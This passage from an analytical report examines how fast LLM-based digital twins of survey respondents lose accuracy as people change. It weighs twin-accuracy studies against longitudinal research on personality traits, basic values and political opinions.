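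A German study supports this reading. In *Synthetic Personalities*, researchers built twins of 500 members of the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested them on 183 held-out questions from the panel. The researchers used Peng's measures and smaller open models, and their best design still reached a correlation of 0.59. The panel covers topics such as employment, family and household equipment, where one answer often implies another. Accuracy was 78.8%, only four points above Peng's figure, which also shows how little a large difference in correlation can affect accuracy.

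Peng and colleagues raise another possibility, that base models were trained on text about well-known surveys and experiments. In their studies, twins showed people's usual preference for a default option in a classic experiment but not in a new version of it. This training may have helped Park's twins too, but it cannot have helped much by itself, because the demographic twins used the same base model and were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

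A twin's starting accuracy therefore depends on the question. It may begin at 0.6 on a question close to its persona data and at 0.2 on one far from it, so an operator who has tested only the first kind will overestimate the twin's accuracy on the second.

### Accurate individuals and inaccurate polls

Companies that survey twins often care more about the average answer than about any one person's. In a large sample, errors about individuals cancel out only if the twins err in different directions, and twins that share a base model tend to err in the same one. On a typical outcome, the average answer of Peng's twins was 0.35 standard deviations from that of the people. Peng and colleagues note that polling about ten real people would estimate the average about as well. For Park's combined twins the difference was 0.16, which by the same arithmetic matches polling about forty people.

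The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published its own test in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. One would expect both faults from twins that rely on group averages and vary too little around them. Richer persona data reduces this problem but does not remove it. The answers of Park's demographic twins had 70% of the spread of real answers, and those of the combined twins had 87%.

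In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. Their simulated sample came within about two points of a real poll on presidential approval and voting intentions for Congress, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, the survey company that published the test, has a commercial interest in the result, but the pattern agrees with Pew's.

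Errors of this size also limit what anyone could learn about ageing from polls of twins. If the twins start seven points off and public opinion moves by four points in a year, comparing the two averages a year later is a poor way to measure how the twins have aged. The gap may even shrink if opinion moves towards the twins' original answers.

### Tests on later answers

A direct test of how twins age would follow the same people and build several versions of each person's twin, using the same amount of persona data from a different year for each version. Every version would answer the same later questions. The people would answer those questions twice within a few weeks, so that researchers could separate real change from noise. Three studies come close enough to this design to be useful, but none does all of it.

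*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* uses the LISS panel, whose Dutch members repeatedly answer core questionnaires on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics, along with one-off surveys on other topics. The study built personas only from information collected before 2023 and compared their answers with what the same people said later. In the main test, the personas drew on the one-off surveys and predicted answers to the 2023 core questionnaires. The best design matched 53.6% of the answers exactly, while a base model with no personal data matched 47.8%. Most of the gain came from 34 background facts about the person, which alone produced exact matches on up to 51.5% of answers.

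In the reverse test, personas with people's most recent core answers had to predict one-off surveys from 2023 and 2024. Unlike most studies of twins, this tested predictions about the same individuals at a later date. The best personas matched 46.7% of answers, compared with 44.5% with no personal data, so knowing someone's answers on nine subjects improved the match by only 2.2 points.

Neither result measures decay. The study used a single cutoff date, so it had no fresher personas to compare with the older ones, and it had no retest to show how many of their own answers people would have repeated. The main test also excluded people's earlier answers to the core questionnaires from the persona data. A persona might therefore have had to infer someone's view of their own health from a survey about something else, which would have been just as hard on the day of that survey. The low scores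 are probably due mostly to error present from the start.

The researchers found that the personas came closest to the overall distribution of answers on family, politics and religion, and they suggest that the stability of political and religious views may be one reason. That would fit with personas going out of date slowly on those subjects. But background facts and earlier surveys also provide more information about those subjects, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. The panel's data could, because members answer the core questionnaires repeatedly. Someone could compare each 2023 answer with the same person's previous one, and could build personas from data ending in different years and have them predict the same later answers.

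Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, varied the time between the survey used to build profiles and the survey used to test them. Their system, NARRIVA, turns a person's answers to a privacy survey into a short written profile, checks whether a model can reproduce the answers from it, and revises the profile where the model fails. They used Pew surveys of American adults from 2014, 2019 and 2023. A model used profiles from an earlier survey to answer a later survey's questions about behaviour, such as use of privacy tools or willingness to share data. For comparison, the researchers also made profiles from the later survey.

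The score measures how much the two distributions of answers overlap. If 60% of real people say yes to a question and 70% of the personas do, the overlap is 0.90. The results in the table below have margins of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04.

| Persona data and gap | Personas from the earlier survey | Personas from the later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, 2019 to 2023 | 0.782 | 0.780 |
| Behaviour, 2014 to 2019 | 0.716 | 0.817 |
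| Behaviour, 2014 to 2023 | 0.676 | 0.780 |
| Attitudes, 2019 to 2023 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| Attitudes, 2014 to 2019 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| Attitudes, 2014 to 2023 | 0.808 | 0.744 |

Fawaz and colleagues conclude that personas based on behaviour carry over well across a few years but degrade over about nine, as technology and habits change. The first and third rows fit this account, but the second does not. From 2014 to 2019, the older personas scored 0.10 below the fresh ones, the same loss as over nine years. Fawaz and colleagues still describe this transfer as a success. Between 2019 and 2023, a gap only one year shorter, there was no loss.

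The losses are therefore associated more with the 2014 survey than with the length of the gap. Behaviour may have changed a great deal between 2014 and 2019 and little afterwards. But the 2014 survey was also much smaller, with 607 people and 51 questions each, and its participants came from a different panel. Any of these differences could have made its personas worse from the start. Ageing alone does not easily explain the attitude results either, since nine-year-old personas did better than new ones. It is more likely that the 2014 survey happened to ask more useful questions about attitudes than that the personas improved with time.

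Even a clean result would have applied only to populations, because different people answered the three surveys and nobody compared a persona with a later answer from its source person. If half of the source people had become more cautious about privacy and the other half less, the overall distribution might have stayed the same while every persona went out of date. A general shift in behaviour, on the other hand, would lower the score even if people kept their positions relative to one another.

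The third study has the longest record but only one source person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on a volunteer's private messages from about ten years, more than 72,000 in all. Some versions of the model could also look up relevant messages before replying. Seven of the volunteer's friends then ranked the model's replies and the real one by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. The friends chose the real reply most often, while five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the simulated replies to the real one.

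Guo and colleagues tested how much history was useful by starting with the most recent year of messages and adding earlier years one at a time. The replies grew more similar to the real ones until the history reached about eight years, then the scores levelled off and fell slightly. They suggest that the oldest messages may contain outdated patterns that dilute the newer ones.

This is weak evidence about ageing, because every version of the twin had the latest year of messages and only the amount of earlier history varied, so no old twin was tested. The scores also measured only the words and phrases shared by the simulated and real replies, and the friends did not rank the replies again for each length of history. If anything, the steady gains up to eight years suggest that fairly old messages still contain something useful about a person, though a model may also benefit from having more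 text to learn from. Training one twin on the first two years, another on the next two and so on, then testing them all on the latest messages, would come much closer to measuring decay.

### Starting error compared with expected loss

None of these tests measures how quickly twins lose accuracy, so comparing that loss with their starting error requires combining measured accuracy with an inferred rate of change in people. The fairest starting figure corrects for unreliability in both the people's answers and the twins'. With that correction, Park and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.74 for their combined twins on ordered questions. A perfect twin would have a correlation of 1, so these twins fall 0.26 short when new.

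At a two-year stability of 0.94, which is about average for GSS opinions, a static twin would lose a further 6% of its accuracy in two years. If people kept changing at that rate without limit, the twin's ageing alone would take about ten years to reduce accuracy as much as its starting error does. If 70% of the differences between people are permanent, as in the curve with a floor, it would take about eighteen years.

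The comparison is even more one-sided for twins like those in the 19 new studies. If the reliability of people's answers there was 0.50, correcting the average correlation of 0.197 for that noise would raise it to only 0.28, and two years of ageing at the same rate would lower that figure to 0.26. Such a twin would hardly improve with newer answers to the same personality scales, but might benefit a great deal from persona data more closely related to the question.

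The accuracy a twin loses with age matches its initial error within two years only where opinions change quickly. At a two-year stability of 0.70, about the lowest in the GSS panels, a twin that also started at 0.74 would lose 30% of its accuracy in two years, slightly more than the 26% it lacked when new.

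## How fast personality traits and basic values change

Psychologists have tracked how the same people's personalities and values change over decades. Traits and values are a good place to start because they influence answers to many narrower questions, and because the studies are large enough to show how the speed of change depends on age. The rates below describe people, so any conclusion about digital twins is an inference.

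### What the questionnaires measure

Respondents to a Big Five questionnaire rate how well short descriptions fit a person. Typical descriptions are "is talkative" for extraversion, "is considerate and kind" for agreeableness, "does a thorough job" for conscientiousness, "worries a lot" for neuroticism and "has an active imagination" for openness. Some studies report emotional stability, which is neuroticism with the scale reversed.

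Basic values are goals that guide a person across many situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten of them in 1992. *One and the same?* describes them as forming four groups in two opposing pairs. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence towards people one knows and universalism towards everyone else). Openness to change (stimulation and self-direction) opposes conservation (tradition, security and conformity). The tenth value, hedonism, lies between self-enhancement and openness. A typical question for measuring values is how important "an exciting life" is as a guiding principle. In the four longitudinal studies in *The Structure of Value Change*, compatible values tended to rise or fall together, and conflicting ones tended to move in opposite directions.

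Researchers measure change in three ways. Rank-order stability, measured by a retest correlation, is the degree to which people keep their positions relative to one another. Mean-level change is a shift in the group's average. Profile stability is the degree to which one person's own ordering of values stays the same. A woman who puts excitement above security at 22 and the reverse at 34 has changed her ordering, regardless of how other people changed.

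For most twins, rank-order stability is the most important measure, because individuals deviate from the average change by much more than the size of that change. Profile stability is more relevant for an agent that makes choices on one user's behalf. Whether to accept a safe job or an adventurous one, for example, depends on how the user weighs safety against adventure, not on how she compares with other people.

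### How well people keep their positions on traits

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, collected 3,217 retest correlations from 152 longitudinal studies and estimated what they would be at a common interval of 6.7 years. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. These correlations are not corrected for noise.

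*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a larger meta-analysis of studies published since 2005, measured rank-order stability across 189 samples and 178,503 people. It also found that stability rises through early life, but found little evidence of an increase after age 25. The newer result deserves more weight because many of the older studies were small and used measures only loosely related to the Big Five. Operators therefore have good reason to expect a 20-year-old's twin to go out of date faster than a 40-year-old's, but much less reason to expect a difference between the twins of a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old. The meta-analysis also found narrow traits less stable than broad ones, so a twin's answers about punctuality, for example, may go out of date sooner than its general level of conscientiousness.

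Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) cites a 1984 estimate by Conley that the stability of traits, corrected for measurement noise, is 0.98 a year. If change accumulates at that rate, stability is 0.87 after 6.7 years. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.80, the raw correlation would be 0.70, in the middle of Roberts and DelVecchio's range for adults. At that rate, a static twin would lose about 2% of its correlation with the person's traits each year.

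Young adults seem to change faster. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports correlations, averaged over the five traits, of 0.68 between the first and third years of medical school, 0.69 between the third and sixth, and 0.56 over the whole period. Applying Heise's three-wave formulas to these correlations gives a reliability of about 0.83 and a six-year stability of 0.68, or roughly 0.94 a year. This 6% annual loss is three times Conley's rate. Each correlation is based on only about 200 students, so the estimate could easily be off by a fair amount, but it fits the lower stability that both meta-analyses found at this age.

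*Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) reports on a large American sample followed for fifty years from adolescence. Participants' traits at the start and end correlated at 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for noise. A chain that loses 2% a year would reach 0.36 by then, while a curve on which 70% of the differences between people are permanent would still be at about 0.70. The corrected result is much closer to the first figure, but it doesn't show which curve fits adults, because the participants were about 16 at the start, when much of their adult personality had yet to form. If their traits at 16 correlated at 0.45 with their traits at 25, and 70% of the differences at 25 were permanent, the fifty-year correlation would also be about 0.31. On either curve, a twin built from a teenager's messages would be a poor guide to the same person at retirement.

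### How much the average person changes

Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight panels from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, covering 166,971 people. They estimated each trait's average level at every age from 15 to 90, correcting for noise and separating out differences between generations. The last column shows the total change spread evenly over the 75 years.

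| Trait | Change from age 15 to 90, in standard deviations | Average change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | −0.10 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | +0.06 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Openness | −0.54 | −0.07 |

A change of a tenth of a standard deviation would move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile. Even a decade of average change in extraversion, the trait that changes most, would be hard to notice in one person.

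Wright and colleagues present their results as evidence that personality is less stable than people believe. Replication Index's *The Myth of Lifelong Personality Development* (2021) takes the opposite view, citing a review by Costa, McCrae and Löckenhoff that calls the age trends modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation per decade. They hardly disagree about the size of the trends, since no rate in the table is higher than that.

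Wright and colleagues also add up the yearly changes regardless of direction, which gives larger totals over the lifespan of 1.29 standard deviations for extraversion and 1.91 for conscientiousness. Some of that movement is real, because a trait can rise in youth and fall later. But each of the 75 yearly steps also contains some sampling error, and when every step counts as positive, the errors add up instead of canceling, so the net figures are safer for estimating how far a twin will fall behind.

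Personality changes faster at some ages than at others, though. The earlier meta-analysis *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006) found that conscientiousness and emotional stability rise most between 20 and 40. *Personality Stability and Change* found slightly less total change over life than earlier estimates, but also found that emotional stability rises more, and for longer, than researchers had thought. Some groups can also depart from the usual pattern. The medical students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations in six years, while their conscientiousness, which normally increases at that age, fell by 0.25.

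### Basic values change about as fast as traits

Researchers have studied values less thoroughly. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019) is a systematic review of the longitudinal studies that used Schwartz's scheme. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most studies of adults lasted between three months and three years and relied on convenience samples. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) is one of the few long studies with a broader sample. It followed 1,599 people in the Dutch LISS panel, which also supplied later answers for testing personas, through seven waves between 2008 and 2020. The panel's questions cover all of Schwartz's ten values except tradition.

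Leijen and colleagues did not correct their correlations for noise, but their seven waves of data make a correction possible. The product of the six correlations between neighbouring waves equals the reliability to the sixth power times the twelve-year stability. The correlation between the first and last waves equals the reliability times the same stability. Dividing the product by this correlation gives the reliability to the fifth power, from which the stability can be calculated. This calculation extends Heise's method and shares its assumptions. The last column of the table shows the result.

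| Value | Sample item | Everyone, raw | Born 1980–92, raw | Born 1946–64, raw | Everyone, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Helpful | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Universalism | Equality | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction | Freedom | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Stimulation | An exciting life | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
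| Achievement | A sense of accomplishment | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Power | Social recognition | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Security | Family security | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Conformity | Obedient | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Average | | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

With noise removed, the twelve-year stability of people's values averages 0.80, or about 0.98 a year, the same as Conley's estimate for traits. The raw twelve-year average is much lower, at 0.44, but the average correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.53, and most of that shortfall from 1 must be noise. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* compared values and personality traits directly and found values nearly as stable over three years.

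The differences in the last column are too small to show which values change fastest. The correction also affects the ranking, moving benevolence from above hedonism to below it. The estimate may be somewhat high because it counts short-lived changes as noise and the sample includes only people who answered all seven surveys.

Noise also explains some surprising results in other studies. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites an Australian study with two-year correlations from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction. The Dutch correlation for power was 0.38 after twelve years. Australians are unlikely to change more in two years than the Dutch do in twelve, so the questionnaire or the sample probably explains the lower Australian correlation.

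Young people's values, like their traits, are less stable than older people's. The youngest Dutch generation, with an average age of 21 in 2008, had the lowest correlations, but it included only 106 people. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports three-year correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 for 19 narrower values. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people aged 20 to 28 at the start. The correlations for the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Any remaining noise lowers these correlations, so real stability was at least 0.91 a year in the first period and 0.94 in the second.

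Evidence is mixed on whether values become less stable in old age. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their value priorities highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined. The oldest Dutch generation also had a lower average correlation than the next oldest, 0.40 against 0.47. Leijen and colleagues suggest that awareness of mortality may change what matters to people, or that cognitive decline may make their answers less reliable. A twin would need new data if the person's values had changed, but its persona data might still be correct if only their answers had become less reliable.

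Mean-level change in values occurs mostly in young people. Over the twelve years of the Dutch panel, the youngest generation came to value stimulation and power less, and security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence more. Older generations changed less, and hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change on average in any generation. The young adults in Vecchione and colleagues' study also came to value conservation and self-transcendence more.

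*Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that, over three years, descriptions of a person's values by people who know them were at least as stable as the person's own. This is some evidence that self-reported values aren't stable merely because people have a fixed image of themselves. It isn't conclusive, since friends can also hold on to an old image of someone.

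### One person's own ordering

Leijen and colleagues also ranked the nine values for each person in 2008 and 2020 and correlated the two rankings. The median correlation was 0.70, which means a typical value moved about two places in the list of nine. The correlation was above 0.84 for a quarter of people and below 0.47 for another quarter. The median was 0.72 for people born between 1946 and 1964 and 0.51 for those born after 1980.

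Even these figures overstate how consistent individuals are, because most people rank values similarly. In the Dutch sample, benevolence was the most important value on average and stimulation the least. In the study of adolescents, overall profile stability was 0.66, but stability was only 0.45 for the distinctive part of the profile, which is how a person's ordering differs from the typical one. A digital twin needs to capture the distinctive part, since a base model can produce the typical ordering without persona data.

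### What a correlation implies for one person

A correlation describes a group, but it also limits how much its members can have changed. Suppose a trait has the same spread at both dates and the group average stays put. In standard-deviation units, the spread of individual changes is

standard deviation of change = √(2 × (1 − r))

When the correlation between two measurements of a trait is r = 0.7, the standard deviation of individual changes is 0.77 times that of the trait itself. If the changes follow a normal curve, about two-thirds of people stay within 0.77 standard deviations of where they began, and one in five moves by more than a full standard deviation. Someone who was exactly average at first has a two-in-three chance of being between the 24th and 76th percentiles later.

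That calculation is correct if 0.7 is true-score stability. If it is a raw correlation from a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80, true-score stability is 0.875 and the spread of real change is 0.50. About one person in twenty then changes by more than a standard deviation, so treating the raw correlation as true-score stability would exaggerate the number of large changes fourfold.

The table applies the formula to true scores. The last two columns show how long stability takes to fall that far at 0.98 a year, the estimate for adults, and at 0.94, a rougher estimate for medical students. Both columns assume that change keeps accumulating at the same rate, which is doubtful over the longer periods, especially for the students, whose rate may not hold as they age.

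| True-score stability | Standard deviation of change | Share changing by more than half a standard deviation | Share changing by more than one | Years at 0.98 | Years at 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 26% | 3% | 5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 43% | 11% | 11 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 52% | 20% | 18 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 62% | 32% | 34 | 11 |

After eleven years, then, the typical adult has moved about six times as far as the largest average trend would imply. The normal curve is also a simplification. Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Trait Stability and Change*, stress that people differ in how fast, when and in which direction they change. In *Sixteen going on sixty six*, 20% to 60% of people, depending on the trait, changed by more than measurement error would readily explain. The rest may have changed very little, even over fifty years. A refresh schedule based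 on the group's correlation would therefore be too frequent for some people and too infrequent for others.

The best prompted twins of Park and colleagues had an average error of 0.47 on the Big Five, compared with 0.65 for predicting the sample average for everyone. If scores are roughly normal, the same formula implies that a person's old questionnaire would be equally inaccurate once its correlation with her current answers had fallen to 0.74. Roberts and DelVecchio report that correlation for people between 50 and 70 after 6.7 years. For someone of that age, a new twin is therefore about as accurate on personality as a questionnaire she filled in nearly seven years ago.

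### Do people foresee their own change?

If people underestimate how much they will change, they will overestimate how long a twin will represent them. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the main personality study, 7,519 adults filled in a short questionnaire about their current personality. They then filled it in again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the forecasts of 18-year-olds with the memories of 28-year-olds, and so on up the age range, so that both groups described the same decade of life.

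People forecast less change in their personality traits than people ten years older remembered. The same was true of Schwartz's values and of preferences such as a favourite type of music or a best friend. The gap for values and preferences narrowed with age but remained among people over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the end of history illusion, because people at every age seem to think they have finished changing.

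People's memories of their past personalities may be wrong. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, argues that the effect would be easier to believe if the study had measured actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this with data from 3,808 American adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Their measure of agreement, on which lower values mean more change, was 0.52 for the Americans' two tests, 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and forecast personality. They concluded that memories were fairly accurate but forecasts were not.

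This comparison is weak because it ignores noise. The Americans took their tests years apart, so separate errors lowered the agreement between them. The other participants gave both sets of answers in one sitting and could adjust the answers they had just given. If the American test had a reliability of 0.80, agreement without noise would have been 0.52 / 0.80, or 0.65, exactly what people forecast. In that case, people forecast roughly the right amount of change but remembered more than had occurred.

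The evidence on preferences is harder to dismiss, since few people misremember who their best friend was. But participants could say only whether each preference would stay the same or change. Suppose each preference has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. "The same" is then the best guess for each of the five, even though, on average, two of them will change. Quoidbach and colleagues avoided this problem by asking another 1,163 people how much they expected to change overall. They found the same pattern, but the comparison again relied on memory.

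More recently, Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans to rate how much 25 characteristics change over life, and compared the ratings with measured change in panel data. The participants rated the Big Five as more stable than nearly everything else, but in the panel data these traits changed as much as many of the other characteristics, including self-esteem and life satisfaction. People therefore underestimate personality change relative to other kinds of change. The study doesn't establish that they underestimate it in absolute terms, because a rating from 0 to 11 can't be converted to standard deviations. The participants were also judging people in general, and Wright and colleagues note that people usually expect to change less than others do.

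The illusion therefore seems plausible, but its size is uncertain, and it affects only an owner's forecast of how long a twin will stay accurate. An owner who decides today that a twin will be good for five years may well be choosing too long a period. Judging the twin's answers five years later requires no forecast, and Wright and colleagues report that people's sense of how they have already changed tends to agree with measured change. But owners have to see the answers to notice that they are out of date, and an agent that negotiates or screens messages on someone's behalf may produce many that its owner never reads.

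## How fast opinions, moral judgements and risk preferences change

People usually ask a twin narrower questions than how extraverted someone is or how much they value security. They ask whether the government should spend more on health care, which of two patients should get a kidney, or whether the person would take a gamble. Answers to such questions vary a great deal from one survey to the next. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how much of that variation is change, how much is noise, and how often people had an opinion to measure at all.

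### Converse and his critics

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analyzed a panel of American voters who answered the same policy questions about every two years over four years. On a typical question, only 13 in 20 people took the same side twice in a row, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have been consistent.

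Converse also found that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answer should have predicted better. He concluded that the public divides into two groups on any issue. One group has a firm opinion and repeats it, while the other has none and answers as if tossing a coin. Under this "black and white" model, if the answers of 13 people in 20 match, about 6 have a real opinion and 14 are guessing, since half of the 14 match by luck. The model fitted answers about the role of government and private business in housing and electricity almost perfectly. It fitted other issues a little less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

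Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead estimated that error from the questions' vague wording and answer options accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers. The amount of error differed only slightly between kinds of respondents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that some people know their opinions while others guess. Achen also pointed out that Converse himself had revised the questions before putting them to congressmen, who found the simple wording difficult to answer.

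Converse had some evidence against the idea that bad question wording makes answers unstable. People who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview answered the same badly worded question as everyone else, yet their answers on that issue were almost as stable as their party loyalty.

Converse and Achen can both explain why the first answer predicts the third so well. Under Heise's three-wave method, equal correlations between all three surveys mean perfect true-score stability and low reliability, so neither was describing opinions that go out of date. They disagreed about where the noise comes from. If Achen was right that everyone has a position, more answers will reveal it to a twin, but if Converse was right that some people are guessing, no amount of persona data will let a twin predict their next answer.

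Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, strengthened Achen's side by averaging several questions on the same subject. Errors that are independent of one another partly cancel in an average. In the summary by Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018), the averages revealed that stable policy opinions are widespread, at least in broad areas of policy. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k equally good questions shows how large the effect can be:

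reliability of the average = k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

If each question has a reliability of 0.40, an average of five has a reliability of 0.77 and an average of ten has 0.87. With a true-score stability of 0.94 over two years, the retest correlation is 0.38 for a single question, 0.72 for five and 0.82 for ten, even though the underlying opinions are equally stable in each case.

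However, an average of ten questions about public spending measures a general attitude to spending. Someone can have a stable general attitude and still guess when asked about the mass transit budget, because she has no opinion on it. The average hides those guesses. Averaging is therefore a better reply to Converse on broad subjects than on single questions, and twins usually have to answer single questions.

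In Zaller and Feldman's (1992) account, people hold many considerations for and against a policy and answer from whichever ones come to mind during the interview, so a changed answer need not be a mistake or a change of mind. Under this account, a twin could copy a person's usual balance of considerations, which repeated answers would reveal even if no single answer did.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

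Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned the question of lasting change into a test between two models. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and temporary influences move her answers around it:

answer now = baseline + temporary influence

In the active updating model, each new influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer:

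answer now = previous answer + new influence

Suppose a woman rates on a four-point scale how much she agrees that a working mother can be as close to her children as one who stays at home. She answers 2 in the first survey and 4 in the second. If her disposition is settled, the best forecast for the third survey is 3, the average of the two, because either answer could have been unusual for her. If she is updating her view, the best forecast is 4, because the first answer no longer matters.

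Two surveys cannot distinguish these models, since both allow any amount of change between one answer and the next. With three, Kiley and Vaisey could estimate how much weight each earlier answer deserves:

expected third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The parameter β measures how predictable the third answer is overall, and φ is the share of the weight given to the second answer. φ is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and approaches 1 if people update their views and the survey measures those views without error.

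They applied the test to 183 questions from the GSS panels of 2006 to 2014. For 75 of them, about 40%, the data favoured a φ of exactly 0.5, which means there was no sign of lasting change. Across all 183 questions, most estimates were between 0.5 and 0.6.

Kiley and Vaisey give the example of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched sides between the first and second surveys. If every switch had been temporary, about 129 of them should have repeated their second answer in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. They report a similarly small share for most questions and no more than 5% for any.

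These shares should probably be about twice as large. If 37 people changed their minds for good, all 37 would keep their new answer, and so would half of the other 220, for a total of 147. The share who really changed is then 1.6%. Doubling the other figures too still leaves lasting change rare on most questions.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the comparison with a method that uses all three answers, not just the prediction of the third. They analysed each panel separately, for a total of 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them and the active updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The active updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun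 at home.

### Why "settled" does not mean that a twin never ages

Noise explains most of the apparent conflict between these results and the two-year stability of about 0.94 for a typical GSS opinion, which implies that a static twin loses 6% of its correlation every two years. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that noise pulls φ towards 0.5. In the earlier worked example, the correlation is 0.70 between neighbouring surveys and 0.66 between the first and third. All the real change in that example lasts, yet φ is only 0.58, within the range where most of the estimates lie. A φ just above 0.5 can therefore mean that few people change, or that people change slowly and the survey measures them badly.

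The later test has a related weakness. It could easily select the settled model when opinions are changing slowly, because each comparison used only one panel's respondents and the criterion for choosing between models penalises complexity.

Longer panels show more lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used panels that ran for up to 36 years and tested a model in which each person's answers could rise or fall in a straight line over time. This model fitted 297 of the 428 questions best, the settled-dispositions model fitted 112 best, and the active-updating model fitted none.

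Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the debate over which model is right has distracted researchers from how much people change. They report that people in Lersch's data moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average, though individuals may have moved much further if rises and falls cancel out in that average. They also fitted Lersch's model to 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. After setting aside short-term fluctuation, they calculated the share of the remaining variation that came from people changing during the panel rather than from lasting differences between them. The median share was 9%, and the highest for any question was 26%.

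This measure understates how far people have moved from where they started, which is what a twin's operator needs to know. It averages over the whole panel, including the middle years, when people are by definition near their own midpoint. For the GSS, the median share was 7% over four years. If people's changes are unrelated to their midpoints, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.80 between their underlying positions in the first and last surveys. The true correlation is probably higher, because lines fitted to three answers pick up some noise. A stability of 0.94 every two years would give 0.88 over four years, so the two approaches produce similar estimates.

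### Which opinions change for good

On some subjects, people's answers change because the world does. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all 183 questions. In the panel where the president changed between the first and second surveys, φ was 0.95, and answers about the old administration barely helped predict answers about the new one. In the panel that fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency, φ was 0.57. A twin built before an election might therefore still give the person's answer about a president who has since left office.

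Changes in public behaviour also tend to last. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that someone who starts going to church makes friends there who help keep the habit going. They found more lasting change in party membership than in whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, but no sign of lasting change in answers to most questions on gender, family, race and civil liberties.

A change in public opinion doesn't reliably show that individuals have changed their minds. Support for both gay marriage and legal marijuana grew in these years. Many people changed their minds about gay marriage, but support for legal marijuana grew mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. An operator who adjusted every twin to match both trends would have made many of them less accurate on marijuana.

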